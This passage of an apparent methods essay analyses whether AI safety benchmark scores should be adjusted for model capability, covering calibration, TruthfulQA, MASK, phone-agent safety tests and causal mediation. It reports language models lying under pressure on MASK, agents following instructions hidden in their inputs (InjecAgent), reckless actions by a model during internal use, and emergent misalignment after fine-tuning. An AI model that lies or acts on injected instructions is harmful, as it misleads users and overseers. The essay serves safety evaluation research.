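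Adjusting for capability measured before the training preserves a real gain but does not remove a scoring artefact, because the artefact depends on the model's capability when it takes the test. Adjusting for capability measured after the training removes the artefact, but a hidden cause such as developer effort then biases the estimate, as in the running example. It is better to remove the artefact from the test itself, which requires information beyond the table of scores, such as the scoring formula or a separate measurement of behaviour.

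### The Brier score: an artefact in the formula

For the Brier score, the formula is enough. The score measures how far a model's stated confidence is from what happens, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence c, and let p be the share of its answers at that confidence that are right. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome splits into two terms:

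Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p·(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error and the second is refinement. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is 90% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, so its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The second model has the better Brier score, although it is overconfident and the first is perfectly calibrated.

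This explains why the Brier score tracked chat models' accuracy much more closely than calibration error alone did (95.5% against 20.1%). Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in image classifiers (98.5% against 15.2%). Dropping the refinement term loses no information about calibration, so it is right to remove this part of the link with capability.

Dropping the term is also better than regressing the Brier score on accuracy, because more accurate models may really be slightly better calibrated, and a regression would remove that difference along with the artefact. Ren and colleagues add that the Brier score can still work for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. It is misleading for comparing models that differ in accuracy.

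But the refinement term depends on more than accuracy. Suppose two models are both right 75% of the time. One states 75% confidence for every answer. The other states 100% confidence for half its answers, all of which are right, and 50% confidence for the rest, half of which are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their refinement terms are 0.1875 and 0.125. The second model is more useful to a doctor who needs to know which answers to check, and calibration error alone does not measure this advantage.

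### TruthfulQA: accuracy renamed, or fewer falsehoods

TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, a model earns a point for choosing the true answer. The scores had an 81.2% correlation with capability and an 83.1% correlation with training compute. There is no formula for separating a TruthfulQA score into knowledge and safety, so people can interpret the correlation in two ways.

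Ren and colleagues consider the test "a rebrand for accuracy". A model that knows more facts picks more true answers, but this doesn't show whether it would mislead anyone on purpose. Base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, fit this reading because their scores also rose with capability, with a correlation of 69.7%.

On the other reading, a model's knowledge makes its advice safer. Suppose a parent asks whether to tilt a child's head back during a nosebleed. Many people believe this is right, but it can make the child swallow blood. A model with the correct information would advise against it, and the child benefits whether or not honesty played a part. Knowledge is then a mediator, and controlling for capability removes a real gain.

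People can accept all the same numbers and still disagree here because they define B, safe behaviour, differently. If it means not spreading falsehoods, knowledge improves it and g is large. If it means saying what one believes, knowledge raises the score without improving the behaviour, and k is large. An analyst has to choose a definition before deciding whether to adjust, and can't make that choice from the correlation.

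The history of TruthfulQA counts against the simplest version of both readings. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that larger models at first did worse on the test because they repeated misconceptions more often, and that even larger models later reversed the trend. For the early models, then, the score did not measure only knowledge, and greater scale did not protect users from falsehoods. Also, a model that can pick the truth from a multiple-choice list may not state it without being asked in a conversation, so part of the correlation could be an artefact even if safe behaviour means not spreading falsehoods.

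### MASK: comparing what a model says with what it believes

An analyst who cares about honesty can avoid the dispute by measuring honesty separately from knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues built MASK, a set of 1,500 examples, for this purpose. In most of them, the researchers first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false, for instance by having it write on behalf of someone who would benefit from the falsehood. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, even if the belief is wrong.

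The researchers could therefore score accuracy and honesty separately. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at +87.3%. The honesty score, which is the percentage of examples on which a model does not lie, correlated with training compute at −59.9%, so greater knowledge did not lead to higher honesty scores.

The negative correlation is partly an artefact, though, because under this definition a model cannot lie about a fact unless it has a consistent belief about it, and the smallest models often have none. The table gives results for five models. The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, includes only the examples on which the model either lied or was openly honest.

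| Model | Accurate beliefs | Openly honest | Lied | Honesty score | Lies among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 49% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 27.5% | 21.5% | 78.5% | 44% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 37.0% | 82% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of all the models tested, but it was openly honest less often than any other. When it took a clear position, it lied roughly half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The last column is also flawed, because it gives a model no credit for declining to answer instead of lying.

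Ren, Agarwal and colleagues made a similar correction by excluding only the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation between honesty and computation stayed negative but became weaker. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. Their data are therefore better evidence that scale did not improve these models' honesty than that it reduced it.

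The researchers also checked their labels. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. When the researchers released GPT-4o from its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that all of these statements are lies. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a thriller scene in which it described its own posture and steady voice and assured the President that all was well. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. GPT-4o's admissions do not remove the doubt, because a model that had only been playing a role would also agree afterwards that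 its statements were untrue.

More capable models may be better at spotting artificial scenarios. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing. A more capable model might therefore play along more often and get a lower honesty score, while being no less honest with real users. However, the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so they may not notice the artificiality when nobody asks.

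Smith and colleagues also question whether a model's belief in one context shows what it believes in another. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the instructions changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a researcher who compared its claim to be Qwen with its usual answer would mistake a change of belief for a lie.

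A model's MASK score can change considerably without any change in its scale. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that alter a model's internal activity as it writes. The best method raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2%, though gains were smaller on the examples about statistics. A capability control is meant to reveal this kind of improvement, but here no control is needed because the comparison is between the same model with and without steering.

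MASK shows whether a model's false statements contradict its own stated beliefs, assuming the model does not treat the scenario as fiction. It does not cover deception by withholding the truth. It also cannot replace TruthfulQA as a measure of falsehoods in general, because a model that sincerely repeats a misconception counts as honest.

It is also unclear how far MASK results carry over to longer interactions. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game, which requires deceiving the other players over many steps. The tests found no statistically significant relationship, but 12 models are too few to rule one out. Success in the game also depends on skill at deception, which MASK does not measure.

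### When incapable models look safe

Capability can also lower a safety score without making a model's choices any worse. Wang and colleagues point out that on AgentHarm, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. The safety score is 1 minus the average share of a harmful task that the agent completes. The benchmark records refusals separately but does not count them in the score. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions. Its safety score could reflect refusals or failed attempts.

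Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, separated these two possibilities for agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments, from real use of more than 130 Chinese apps, when the next action decides whether the user is harmed. For example, a user asks the agent to download a song, and the app shows a page that demands a paid subscription. Asking the user first is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. An agent that does neither, for instance by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen, avoids the payment without showing good judgement.

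The researchers marked a safe and an unsafe action for each moment and sorted every response into safe, unsafe or no useful action. They measured general capability separately, on 7,168 steps of ordinary phone tasks. The table covers the 684 moments they could score automatically. "Harmless" includes both safe responses and those with no useful action. The percentages and the correlations of 0.91 and 0.24 come from the researchers' figures, and the other two correlations follow from the same data.

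| Agent | General capability | Harmless | Took a relevant action | Safe action | Safe among relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 89.6% | 72.4% | 62.0% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 85.8% | 73.4% | 59.2% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 92.1% | 65.8% | 57.9% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 75.4% | 61.8% | 37.3% | 60.3% |
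| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 45.9% | 17.4% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 58.5% | 52.0% | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 90.5% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 66.7% |
| Correlation with capability | | −0.01 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.24 |

AutoGLM is by far the weakest agent, but only Claude Opus 4.6 is more often harmless. AutoGLM took the safe action in 19.0% of the moments, and most of its harmless responses accomplished nothing. In the 77 moments that required it to avoid a trap such as a deceptive pop-up, it never took the safe or the unsafe action, so it was scored as 100% harmless and 0% safe.

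Capability correlates strongly with whether an agent manages a relevant action (0.91) but only weakly with whether that action is safe (0.24). Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability is not a reliable guide to safe choices. But with only eight agents, a single one can determine the result. Without AutoGLM, capability's correlation with safe choices rises from 0.24 to 0.71, and its correlation with harmlessness from −0.01 to 0.70. Neither estimate is precise, and the data do not show that capability is unrelated to good judgement.

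The rate of safe choices among relevant actions also has a weakness, because each agent is judged on different moments. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from 195 moments and Seed's 80.7% from 502. AutoGLM made 80 of its 130 safe choices, and no unsafe ones, in cases where the agent should check with the user. Those cases are weak evidence of how it would choose on screens it cannot yet operate.

An experiment on the agents themselves gives stronger evidence that inability can look like safety. Tang and colleagues withheld the screenshot in 200 of the moments, leaving the agents only the instruction and the history. Averaged over five agents, the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the agents looked safer on a test that counts only harm. But the share of safe actions also fell, from about 52% to 19%, and the share of responses with no useful action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%.

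Agents can give useless responses for reasons other than inability. When the researchers changed the instructions to let agents act without asking if the user had already given enough permission, Claude Opus 4.6's share of useless responses rose from 38.0% to 51.5%, although its abilities were the same. Some useless responses may also have been reasonable actions that the researchers had not marked as safe. In 98 of them, the agent turned to the user when the marked safe action was something else. Counting all 98 as safe raised no agent's safe-action rate by more than 4.8 points and left the ranking unchanged.

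If an agent does nothing useful, nobody knows whether it would have chosen safely had it been able to act, so an analyst can report a range. The low end is the share of safe actions, which counts all these cases as unsafe, and the high end is the share of harmless responses, which counts them all as safe. The range is 62.0% to 89.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19.0% to 90.5% for AutoGLM. Wang and colleagues did something similar on InjecAgent, which tests whether agents follow instructions hidden in the data they read. Only 38.7% of one model's outputs were valid, so they scored the model twice, counting every invalid output first as safe and then as a successful attack.

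The width of AutoGLM's range matters if its developer improves the agent. Suppose it learned to take a relevant action at every moment and still chose safely two times out of three. Its unsafe actions would rise from 9.5% to 33.3%, even though its judgement had not changed. If safe behaviour means good judgement, the fall in the harmlessness score is an artefact, and adjusting for capability is right. But the same adjustment would hide a real increase in unwanted payments and leaked messages for the phone's owner.

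## Which gains should count: the case for adjusting and the case against

Even when a test measures safe behaviour accurately, people can disagree about whether a gain that came through capability counts as progress in safety. The case for excluding such gains starts from the forecast that developers will make models more capable anyway, so the gains would have come without any safety research. Ren and colleagues argue along these lines, although they recommend better benchmarks rather than adjusted scores.

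### The argument for differential progress

Their starting point is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that as computing power becomes more available, methods tuned to a fixed amount of it lose out to methods that can use more. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should look past the flaws of present models and work on those that larger models will still have. Their argument has four steps:

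1. Models will become more capable whatever safety researchers do.
2. Some safety properties improve as models become more capable, so they need little dedicated research.
3. The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability across existing models shows which properties these are.
4. Researchers should therefore work on the other properties, and developers should claim progress in safety only when they have gone beyond the general trend.

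The argument assumes that the benchmark captures the property well. If it does, and its scores correlate highly with capability, Ren and colleagues write that "the safety property will likely be improved in more capable models", even if current models do badly. They accept that capability can make a model safer in that respect, but object to putting scarce effort into an improvement they expect anyway. They also think safety work may get only a small computing budget once AI systems begin to automate AI research, which would make that effort more wasteful.

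### Would the gain have come anyway?

Few people dispute that models will become more capable. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues studied, the capability score correlated at 96.5% with the computation used in training, and developers keep using more computation. But this forecast is for the whole field, so it doesn't settle whether the capability added by one particular method would have arrived without it.

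In the running example, the method adds 2 points of capability and makes a model 8 points safer, 2 points directly and 6 through capability. Suppose ordinary progress also adds 2 points of capability a year. If the method only brings forward capability that other work would soon have produced, a model trained without it catches up on capability after a year, and the safety gap between the two models shrinks to 2 points. If the method's capability gain instead adds to ordinary progress, the gap stays at 8.

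The argument for ignoring the 6 points is therefore strongest when capability gains replace one another and the decision concerns the distant future, but it is weak for people who use the model during that first year. A method that makes a model more capable sooner also brings any harm from that capability sooner.

A correlation also doesn't show how fast safety improves. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can be 100% even when the most capable model is barely safer than the least capable one. In the first invented example, S = 30 + 0.6·C, so a model with a capability of 60 scores 66 on safety. If some use requires a safety score of 90, capability has to reach 100, which takes four years at 10 points a year. With a slope of 0.06 and the same starting score, it would take forty years, although the correlation would be the same. Someone who needs a safe model next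 year should support dedicated research in both cases.

### Safety work that is already part of the trend

Capable models may score well partly because developers have done more safety work on them, as the LessWrong commenter objected. This would undermine the claim that such properties need no dedicated research. In the earlier example where only safety work affects safety, each extra unit of capability predicts 3.2 more points of safety. If developers trust this prediction and stop adding safety work, it will fail, because capability will keep rising but safety won't.

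Some of Ren and colleagues' own figures suggest that tuning strengthens the link between benchmark scores and capability. MT-Bench, which tests for answers that people prefer, correlated with capability at 64.2% among base models and 78.7% among chat models. TruthfulQA scores rose by 30.8 for each unit of capability in base models and by 38.2 in chat models. These slopes are only roughly comparable because the researchers computed capability separately for the two groups. Tuning a model to follow instructions also does more than make it safer.

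Comparing models from one developer gives mixed evidence for the idea that safety comes with capability. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of the company's measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Sonnet 5 still fell short of the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which fits this idea. However, Anthropic found the later Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview.

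The system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, shows how much dedicated safety work can matter. Anthropic noticed reckless behaviour during internal use and changed the training several times in response. Nearly all the significant incidents, including the most severe, involved versions from before the final one. Those earlier versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, so the later changes do not explain the whole improvement. These results come from Anthropic's own assessments.

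Correlations can also change over time. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic, which would make sycophancy a good target for dedicated research. They thought the trend might reverse, as it had for TruthfulQA. Anthropic now reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but one pair of models does not establish a new trend, and dedicated training may have produced the improvement. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations whenever developers adopt new training techniques.

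### A complete success would leave no residual

Ren and colleagues want to judge a new safety technique partly by how closely it ties safety to scale. They say that if developers widely adopt a technique that makes robustness rise with capability, researchers can move on to other problems. Ideally, researchers would find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability.

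A residualized score cannot detect this kind of success. Suppose that every model scores 60 on safety, whatever its capability. Researchers then invent a technique that makes models use their capability to behave more safely:

S = 60 + 0.6·(C − 50)

Once every developer uses the technique, models with capabilities of 50, 60 and 70 score 60, 66 and 72 on safety. A line fitted to the panel passes through all three models, so each has a residual of 0, as it did before the technique existed. The most capable model is 12 points safer than before, but an analyst who looks only at residuals reports no change.

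An analyst can see the benefit by comparing the slope with the technique (0.6) to the slope without it (0). This fits Ren and colleagues' criterion, but the slope alone can mislead. A technique that changed the scores to 48, 54 and 60 would also give a slope of 0.6, although it made the two weaker models less safe and helped none. The analyst also needs to look at the scores themselves.

### Fewer failures, more damage

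Greater capability can raise a model's safety score and still increase the total risk, because most safety scores count how often a model misbehaves but not how much damage it does each time. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) use the usual definition from safety engineering, in which risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. They point out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with harmful projects, such as designing a weapon, that GPT-2 could not. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

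Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially every dimension it can measure, but also as probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Tests of the model's tendencies showed less risk than tests of earlier models did. The added risk came from greater capability, which allows more harmful mistakes, and from new uses in which people give the model more freedom and watch it less closely.

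Adjusting for capability doesn't solve this problem. Suppose, for example, that each 10-point increase in capability halves the number of failures but quadruples the damage from each one.

| Model | Capability | Failures per 100,000 tasks | Damage per failure | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Newer | 60 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The raw score improves because the newer model fails half as often. If other models follow the same pattern, the newer model fails as often as its capability predicts, so the adjusted score shows no change. But the damage has doubled. Adjusting adds no information about severity, although reducing the reported gain may look cautious.

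Ren and colleagues are right that AI does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable. But an adjusted score compares a model with the norm for its capability, and that norm may be getting more dangerous. To keep total damage at 10, the newer model would have to fail only 2.5 times per 100,000 tasks. An analyst concerned with total risk should compare the model's actual failure rate with that figure, and calculating the figure requires an estimate of the damage.

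The analyst also needs to know how often people make harmful requests. Yu and colleagues estimate harmful exposure by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. Requests for hateful or toxic content are also more common, so their estimated rate of harmful exposure is about 7 in 100,000 queries, compared with 1 in 100,000 for self-harm. The researchers call these figures frequencies rather than probabilities because a benchmark's prompts may differ from what people write.

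### Holding the model constant

Comparing the same starting model with and without the safety method would avoid much of the dispute. In the running example, this comparison gives the full 8 points. It counts safety gains that come from capability the method adds, and excludes only those a developer could get by switching to a larger model.

Ren and colleagues doubt that such a rule would last once a metric that tracks capability becomes popular. Their clearest example is BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. In one version, the text leaves the answer open, so a model can fall back on a stereotype. In the other, the text contains the answer, so the questions mostly test reading. BBQ's creators presented the second version as a comparison for the first. Scores on the second version correlate with capability at 76.8%, yet model developers including Google DeepMind have reported it as a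 measure of safety.

This does not show that such rules always fail. Ren and colleagues note that researchers commonly hold the model constant when they test how well models detect inputs unlike their training data.

Building the control into the test, as Ren and colleagues prefer, works for calibration, but few other scores can be separated from capability as cleanly. If the designers of a refusal test removed questions until its correlation with capability disappeared, they might remove the disguised requests that a model needs good understanding to refuse. The test would then fail to measure gains from better understanding, just as an adjusted score does.

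### Which decision needs which quantity

Whether to adjust depends on what someone plans to do with the result. The figures in the table come from the running example without hidden effort.

| Decision | Quantity needed | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a model to deploy | Unadjusted difference in safe behaviour, along with the severity of failures | 8 points |
| Credit a method with what it did | Total effect, from the same starting model | 8 points |
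| Credit a method with more than added capability | Direct effect | 2 points |
| Allocate research effort | Forecast of the default trend, and what the research would add to it | Between 2 and 8 points |
| Claim that a model behaves more safely | Unadjusted difference | 8 points |
| Claim progress beyond general capability | Direct effect | 2 points |

When a company chooses between two models, it doesn't matter to its customers whether a model refuses dangerous requests because of safety training or because it understands the requests better. Adjusting for capability could even lead the company to pick the less safe model, if that model is safer than expected for its capability.

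People who credit a method with only its direct effect want to know whether it offers anything that ordinary capability work does not. That question is fair but harder to answer, because hidden developer effort can distort the estimate.

To decide where to direct research effort, a funder needs to know what will happen without the research. The plain correlation between safety and capability can help with this forecast, but a residualized score can't, because it removes the trend with capability. The funder must also estimate what the research would add. In the running example, that is 8 points at first, and later 2 points if ordinary progress makes up the difference in capability or 8 if it doesn't.

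Public claims are the hardest case. Ren and colleagues advise developers not to claim improved safety unless they have made differential progress. They worry about companies that present a larger model as evidence of responsible development, grant applicants who describe capability research as safety research, and papers that count as safety work because of who wrote them. In each case, the misleading part is the explanation of where the improvement came from. A developer can truthfully say that its new model gives fewer dangerous answers, even if scale alone produced the change. But it should not credit its safety research without evidence that the research helped. A claim that the model is safer overall also needs evidence about severity, which neither the raw nor the adjusted score provides.

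### The same dispute over the pay gap

Economists who study pay have long faced a similar choice. An employer may pay a woman less than a man for the same job, but sex can also affect pay through the jobs that people end up in:

sex → occupation → pay, with a further arrow from sex to pay

Blau and Kahn (2016), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, compared the hourly earnings of full-time workers in the United States in 2010.

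| Characteristics held fixed | Women's pay as a share of men's | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| Education, experience, ethnicity and region | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus occupation, industry and union coverage | 91.6% | 8.4% |

Education and experience explain little of the gender wage gap, but occupation and industry account for about half. Blau and Kahn publish the adjusted gap both with and without occupation and industry because these variables are ambiguous. A person's occupation may reflect skill and commitment, or discrimination by employers in hiring and promotion.

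Commentators disagree about which figure to quote for the gender pay gap. The columnist Robert Samuelson welcomed an adjusted gap of 8% as more accurate than the usual 21%. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (2016) replied that the unadjusted figure leaves out some relevant controls, but that discrimination also influences which occupations people enter. The Economic Policy Institute warns that adjusted figures can "radically understate" discrimination, because it can occur at every stage before an employer sets someone's pay.

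The adjusted figure also has a good defence. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, shows that under its causal model a regression with these controls correctly estimates discrimination in setting wages. The raw gap also includes discrimination in education and access to occupations, as well as differences in the occupations that men and women prefer. So neither figure isolates total discrimination.

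Occupation plays the same role in the pay dispute as capability does in the safety dispute, but the incentives are reversed. An employer accused of underpaying women benefits from adjusting, which makes the gap smaller, while an AI developer that wants credit for safety benefits from reporting the raw gain, which is larger. In both cases it is reasonable to be suspicious of whoever chose the figure, but their motives don't determine which causal paths should count.

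American law doesn't always use the same figure either. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, quote a federal appeals court's view that the central question is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age and everything else had been the same. They show that this describes a natural direct effect. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes another doctrine, disparate impact, which concerns outcomes. Under it, a practice that looks neutral may count as discrimination if it harms a protected group, but the law may allow it if it is relevant to the job.

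Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect that runs along paths people consider unacceptable, and argue that these paths depend on the setting. A fitness test that fewer women pass may justify hiring fewer women on a building site but not in an accounting office, even though the causal diagram and the data could be identical in both cases. Data can help estimate how much of a difference runs along each path, but whether a path is acceptable depends on what the job requires and what people consider fair.

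Two analysts may agree that a safety method adds 2 points directly and 6 through capability, and still disagree about whether to count 8 points of progress or 2. More data would not settle this, because they already agree on the facts. The analyst who counts 8 may care about the people who use the model now, while the one who counts 2 may care about which problems will remain in ten years.

Analysts could also count only some of the paths through capability. *PopResume* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen job applications, separates the effects of race or sex on hiring decisions that run through job qualifications from those that run through details that stand in for race or sex. A single capability score combines different paths. An analyst could instead separate them and count the gain from recognising harmful requests, but not a gain that occurs only because the model has learned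 what graders reward.

According to *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), social consensus and law usually settle which paths are acceptable in employment. AI safety researchers have no comparable agreement, and the standard Ren and colleagues propose is one possible answer.

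## How to report the direct and the mediated part

People who agree on which causal paths should count still need to know how much of a safety gain comes through each one. A randomised comparison measures the total gain, but splitting it into a direct part and a part that comes through capability requires further assumptions. An analyst who publishes the split should state them.

### What must hold before anyone can split a gain

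A common cause can spoil the split in four ways.

| Common cause that must be absent | How it could arise among AI models | Does assigning the method at random rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded cause of the method and safety | A developer gives the method to its newest models, which also get more of its other safety work | Yes |
| Unrecorded cause of the method and capability | Developers with large computing budgets can afford both the method and longer training | Yes |
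| Unrecorded cause of capability and safety | Developers who put in more effort get models that are both more capable and safer | No |
| Cause of capability and safety that the method itself changes | The method teaches a model to reason at greater length, which improves both its exam answers and its judgement of harmful requests | No |

Randomly assigning the method makes the models with and without it alike, on average, in everything that came before it. But capability is not randomly assigned, and it also depends on things other than the method. Small (2018) illustrates this problem in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability* with a trial of care for elderly people with depression. Researchers randomly assigned some patients to a specialist who worked with them and their doctors, and these patients improved more than the others. The researchers then asked how much of the improvement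 came from greater use of antidepressants. Other illnesses during the trial may have made patients reluctant to take another drug and also worsened their depression, and randomly assigning the specialist does not remove this confounding. The usual regression assumes that the mediator is as good as random given the treatment and the recorded covariates, an assumption called sequential ignorability.

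The natural direct and indirect effects require all four conditions. They involve a hypothetical model that has the method but keeps the capability it would have had without the method. If the method lengthens a model's reasoning, and reasoning affects both the safety and capability scores, this model would have to reason at length for its safety score and briefly for its capability score at the same time. The controlled direct effect, which sets every model to the same chosen capability, requires less. The analyst must still have a record of every cause that safety shares with the method or with capability, but some of these causes may be consequences of the method.

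### Sequential g-estimation

Sequential g-estimation is a way to calculate the direct effect under these weaker conditions. It has three steps:

1. Regress S on T, C and every recorded common cause of C and S. Keep only the coefficient on C, which estimates b, the points of safety that each point of capability adds.
2. Subtract b·C from each model's safety score. The result estimates the score the model would have at a capability of 0.
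3. Regress this new score on T alone. The coefficient on T is the direct effect.

In the running example, the first regression gives b = 3. Models with the method average 2 on capability and 8 on safety, so their new score averages 8 − 3 × 2 = 2. Models without it average 0, so the difference is 2, which is the correct direct effect. The residualized score gave 1 because the slope of its line of S on C included some of the method's own effect.

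With only T, C and S, the procedure always gives the same answer as the coefficient on T in the full regression. It becomes useful when the method changes a common cause of capability and safety. Let L be the length of a model's reasoning, and suppose

L = T + w

C = T + L + v

S = T + 3·C + L + e

where w has a variance of 0.25 and v a variance of 0.75. The method still raises capability by 2 points and safety by 8. Six of the 8 points come through capability. Of the other 2, the method adds one by itself and one by lengthening the reasoning.

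| Analysis | Estimate for the method |
|---|---|
| Regression on T and C | 1.5 |
| Regression on T, C and L | 1 |
| Sequential g-estimation, with L in the first regression only | 2 |

Leaving L out of the regression biases the estimate because L is then a hidden common cause, but including it also holds the length of reasoning fixed, which removes the one point of safety that longer reasoning adds. Sequential g-estimation uses L to estimate b correctly and then drops L. Small recommends this correction when a trial has recorded common causes that arose after the treatment began.

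The procedure does not help if the common cause is unrecorded. In the version of the running example with hidden developer effort, the first regression gives a capability coefficient, b, of 6 instead of 3. The new score for models with the method then averages 8 − 6 × 2 = −4, the same wrong answer as before. If the analyst had recorded effort and included it in the first regression, b would be 3 and the answer would be 2.

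The ordinary standard error from the last regression is also unreliable, because it treats b as exactly known. It is safer to repeat all three steps on many resampled sets of models and see how much the answer varies.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden cause can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how much it would matter. *Omitting continuous covariates in binary regression models* (Gasparin, Scarpa and Stanghellini, 2023) describes the aim as finding how strong an unmeasured variable's associations must be to reverse the sign of an effect or explain it away.

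For a hidden cause of capability and safety, the calculation is short. Let k be the amount by which the hidden cause inflates the slope on capability. In the example with hidden effort, the fitted slope is 6, so the true b is 6 − k. Random assignment has already established that the method raises safety by 8 points and capability by 2. Therefore

direct effect = 8 − 2·(6 − k) = −4 + 2·k

| Inflation of the slope, k | True effect of a point of capability | Direct effect of the method |
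|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Every row of the table fits the same scores and has a total effect of 8, but the reported harm of −4 disappears if hidden causes account for a third of the apparent benefit of capability.

To judge whether k = 2 is plausible, it helps to express k in shares of variance. Let p be the share of the variance in capability that the hidden cause explains among models with the same T. Let q be the share of the variance in safety that it explains among models with the same T and C. Then

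k = √(V·q·p/(1 − p))

where V is the variance of safety among models with the same T and C, divided by the variance of capability among models with the same T. The analyst can calculate V from the scores. If e has a variance of 9, V is 25 here. A hidden cause that explained about 33% of the variance in both cases would make k equal 2. Effort in this example explains 36% and 64%, which gives k = 3.

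Recorded variables can help in judging whether a hidden cause could be strong enough to remove the −4. If release date alone explained 40% of the variation in both, such a cause would be plausible.

When developers choose which models get the method, a hidden cause can also link the method directly to safety. Gasparin and colleagues give an approximate formula for this case when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a model refuses a request. Suppose X is the amount of safety training a model has had and W is the hidden cause, both in standard deviations and normally distributed. If an analyst who ignores W finds that X has a coefficient of η on the log odds of refusal, the true coefficient is about

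η·√(1 + (3/π²)·β²·(1 − ρ²)) − β·ρ

where β is the effect of W on the log odds and ρ is the correlation between W and X. If η is 0.15, a hidden cause with β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3 reduces it to about 0.005. With ρ = 0.4, it becomes negative.

The square root corrects for the shift in odds ratios mentioned earlier. That shift also makes logistic coefficients a poor way to measure mediation. Suppose a method doesn't change capability and has a coefficient of 0.5 in a regression that includes capability, where each standard deviation of capability adds 1 to the log odds. By the same researchers' approximation, the coefficient would be about 0.44 if the regression left out capability. An analyst who compared the two coefficients would wrongly conclude that the method had an effect through capability.

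### Designs that need fewer assumptions

Applying the method to one copy of a base model and leaving another copy alone avoids most of these problems. The copies start with the same training data, team and capability, so the unadjusted difference in safety is the total effect of the method, apart from chance differences between training runs. Averaging over several runs reduces those differences, and repeating the comparison on several base models shows whether the effect is general.

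The other copy should ideally get comparable training too, because any further training can change a model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use such controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which presents a benchmark for emergent misalignment. This is a model's tendency to misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also fine-tuned a copy on the same prompts with harmless answers.

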